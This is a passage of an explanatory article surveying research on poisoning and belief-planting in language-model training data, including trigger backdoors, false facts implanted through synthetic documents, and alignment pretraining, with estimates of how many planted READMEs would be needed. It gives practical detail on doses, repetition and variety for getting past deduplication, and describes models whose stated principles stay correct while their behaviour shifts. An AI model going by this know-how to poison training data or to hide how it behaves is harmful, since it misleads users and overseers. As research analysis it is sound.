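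Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares of poisoned data only for the attack that makes a model produce gibberish. Its effect still persisted through chat training when poisoned data made up 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, so that figure can't be applied to the false beliefs.

The near-duplicate removal used for a dataset like The Stack would also have deleted nearly all of their planted text. They wrote 40 training questions for each of the 100 comparisons, or 4,000 different conversations. The published examples are only a few dozen tokens long, so they must have repeated the conversations hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens.

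### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues used more varied text and tested more thoroughly whether a model had absorbed it. They chose 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The team mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a finished 70-billion-parameter chat model, on one fact at a time.

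Slocum and colleagues then gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. For the cake temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The model kept treating most of the plausible facts as true throughout, and often defended them.

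Planted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems. But when asked to find the mistake in a text about the law, it identified the law as false. Someone who tests a planted claim with only one kind of question could easily overestimate how well a model has learned it.

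In training runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, the false facts usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Adding more documents continued to strengthen the least plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents themselves:

- Documents that stated the fact directly and agreed with each other worked better than vague or inconsistent ones. Realism mattered much less.
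- A wider variety of documents made little difference to direct questions, but it helped the model apply the fact elsewhere.
- Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible facts. For implausible ones it was worse.
- Attributing the fact to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference.

If a famous institution's name adds nothing, as in the last result, a high star count probably doesn't make a model more likely to accept a README's claims either. This is an inference, because the documents in the experiment had no star counts.

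The doses were measured under conditions that nobody can create by uploading to GitHub. Half of the documents in the fine-tuning data supported the false fact, and no further training followed. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing models trained on false statements with models trained on equally many true ones, but its false documents still made up 21% to 35% of the text. In pretraining, planted READMEs would be mixed with billions of tokens on other subjects, and the model would then go through several more stages of training. It might need a much larger dose, and none of these experiments measures how much larger.

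### Text about how AI systems behave

The student's sentence, "AI assistants tell their users when they have made a mistake," describes a behaviour rather than a fact like a baking temperature. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which varied what models read about AI during pretraining to test whether stories of treacherous machines make models more treacherous.

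The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected data (midtraining). One model received the ordinary data. Another received the same data without documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human characters. Two more received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

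The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. Of these, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of bad choices before any chat training.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
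| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the larger effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. The negative documents had a small effect that did not carry over.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same chat training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on negative documents also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. If so, planting unflattering stories about AI could have the opposite of the intended effect.

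The two models with added documents each received about 5.5 billion tokens of them. That is a very large amount, but the filter also flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, or some 46 billion tokens, so the added documents competed with other text and made up roughly a tenth of the total on the subject. Each article-based scenario had about 2,800 positive documents, or 2 million tokens. That is close to the amount at which Slocum and colleagues' false facts began to take hold, though this may be a coincidence, since the scenarios overlap and documents for one could have helped with others.

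In another run, Tice and colleagues got most of the effect with 500 million tokens of positive documents instead of 5.5 billion, added in the last 1% of training before the chat stage. After chat training, that model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given positive documents throughout. The author of a README can't choose to have it placed at the end of training, as a model's developer can.

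A choice between two options is also an artificial test of behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their chat training did not include reinforcement learning, which commercial developers now use heavily. The chat training focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and did little to target the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios, so training aimed at those behaviours might have closed the gap.

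### Replies in 2026

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea in March 2026 on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, about 340 million tokens, another on as many negative ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason using reinforcement learning, but gave them no safety training.

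The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on positive and negative documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the average differences were not significant. So the documents affected answers to similar questions but hardly affected the models' behavior in realistic situations. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training.

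In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at how easily later training undoes such an effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

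Next they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that clearly favoured the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers about its principles still stated the rules correctly and ranked them above profit, so a tester who asked only about those principles would have found nothing wrong.

In a third test, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. The other two appeared only in the earlier documents. The model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. These are the most favourable conditions for seeded claims about behaviour, because later training left out two rules that the documents could supply. The effect shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing an AI following the two rules with general descriptions,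 like the student's sentence.

### The doses in READMEs

None of these experiments used READMEs, and nearly all of the planted text entered the training data without a licence check, near-duplicate removal or quality scoring. The table only converts token counts into the equivalent number of 1,000-token READMEs.

| Experiment | What the text taught | Planted tokens | READMEs | Share of the training text at that stage |
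|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 420 | 0.00016–0.0035% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Slocum and colleagues | One false fact, first signs | 1–5 million | 1,000–5,000 | About half |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 biased comparisons | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter of rules | 190 million | 190,000 | Half |
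| OpenAI | Good or bad AI behaviour | 340 million | 340,000 | All |
| Tice and colleagues, late | Good AI behaviour | 500 million | 500,000 | Half |
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | Good AI behaviour | 5.5 billion | 5.5 million | 1% |

The first row has 420 READMEs and not 250 because the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

If claims about AI depend on the share of the data, the last row understates how many documents it would take. One percent of StarCoder2's 913 billion tokens would be about 9 million READMEs, one for every nine Markdown files in its repository data. The 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would be about 900,000. It is unknown whether the number or the share matters for such claims, because nobody seems to have repeated the 250-document study with a contested claim, keeping the number of documents fixed while the dataset grows.

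The conversion also assumes that the whole README is about the claim. The student's sentence has 12 tokens, and the rest of the file is about renaming photographs. Reaching a million tokens with that sentence alone would take 83,000 READMEs.

### What helps a claim and what stands in its way

A model is probably most likely to learn a claim when there is little other text on the subject. Slocum and colleagues found that the easiest claims to implant were about plausible events from after the model's original training data ended, which nothing in that data contradicted. A few documents could likewise shape what a model learns about an obscure software library or a product with few reviews, though this is an inference from fine-tuning experiments.

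Repetition also helps, but repeated text on GitHub has to get past duplicate removal. *Layer of Truth* (2025) compares repeated misinformation in training data to the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a statement because they have encountered it often. A hundred different projects that independently describe the same experience would all stay in the data, and Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that such variety also helps a model apply what it has learned. One person with an agenda would have to produce the variety that arises naturally when many people honestly share an opinion.

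Training on the same data several times might reduce the number of documents needed. The largest StarCoder2 model was trained for four or five passes over its data, so 250 READMEs would have appeared about 1,100 times. Slocum and colleagues' results with repeated documents suggest that such repeats have some effect if the claim is plausible. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment with planted code, however, more passes weakened the effect.

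Contrary sources are a serious obstacle for any claim about AI in general. Tice and colleagues needed billions of tokens, or hundreds of millions at the end of training, to outweigh what the web already says about AI. Developers may also add their own text about AI. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes building the desired character into a model from the start of pretraining, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests the approach on a single value, compassion for animals. If developers adopt these methods, a stranger's READMEs will compete with text that developers wrote for the same purpose and can repeat as often as they like.

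Later training is probably the biggest obstacle for the student. Across these experiments, planted material tended to survive when later training didn't cover the subject and to fade when it addressed the subject directly. Developers have good reason to train assistants to admit mistakes, and Baines and colleagues' 164 examples show that a little direct training can override what a model learned from a great deal of text. If a future model does admit its errors, that training is far more likely to be the cause than anyone's README. A false statement about an obscure library could last longer, because no developer is likely to think of correcting it.
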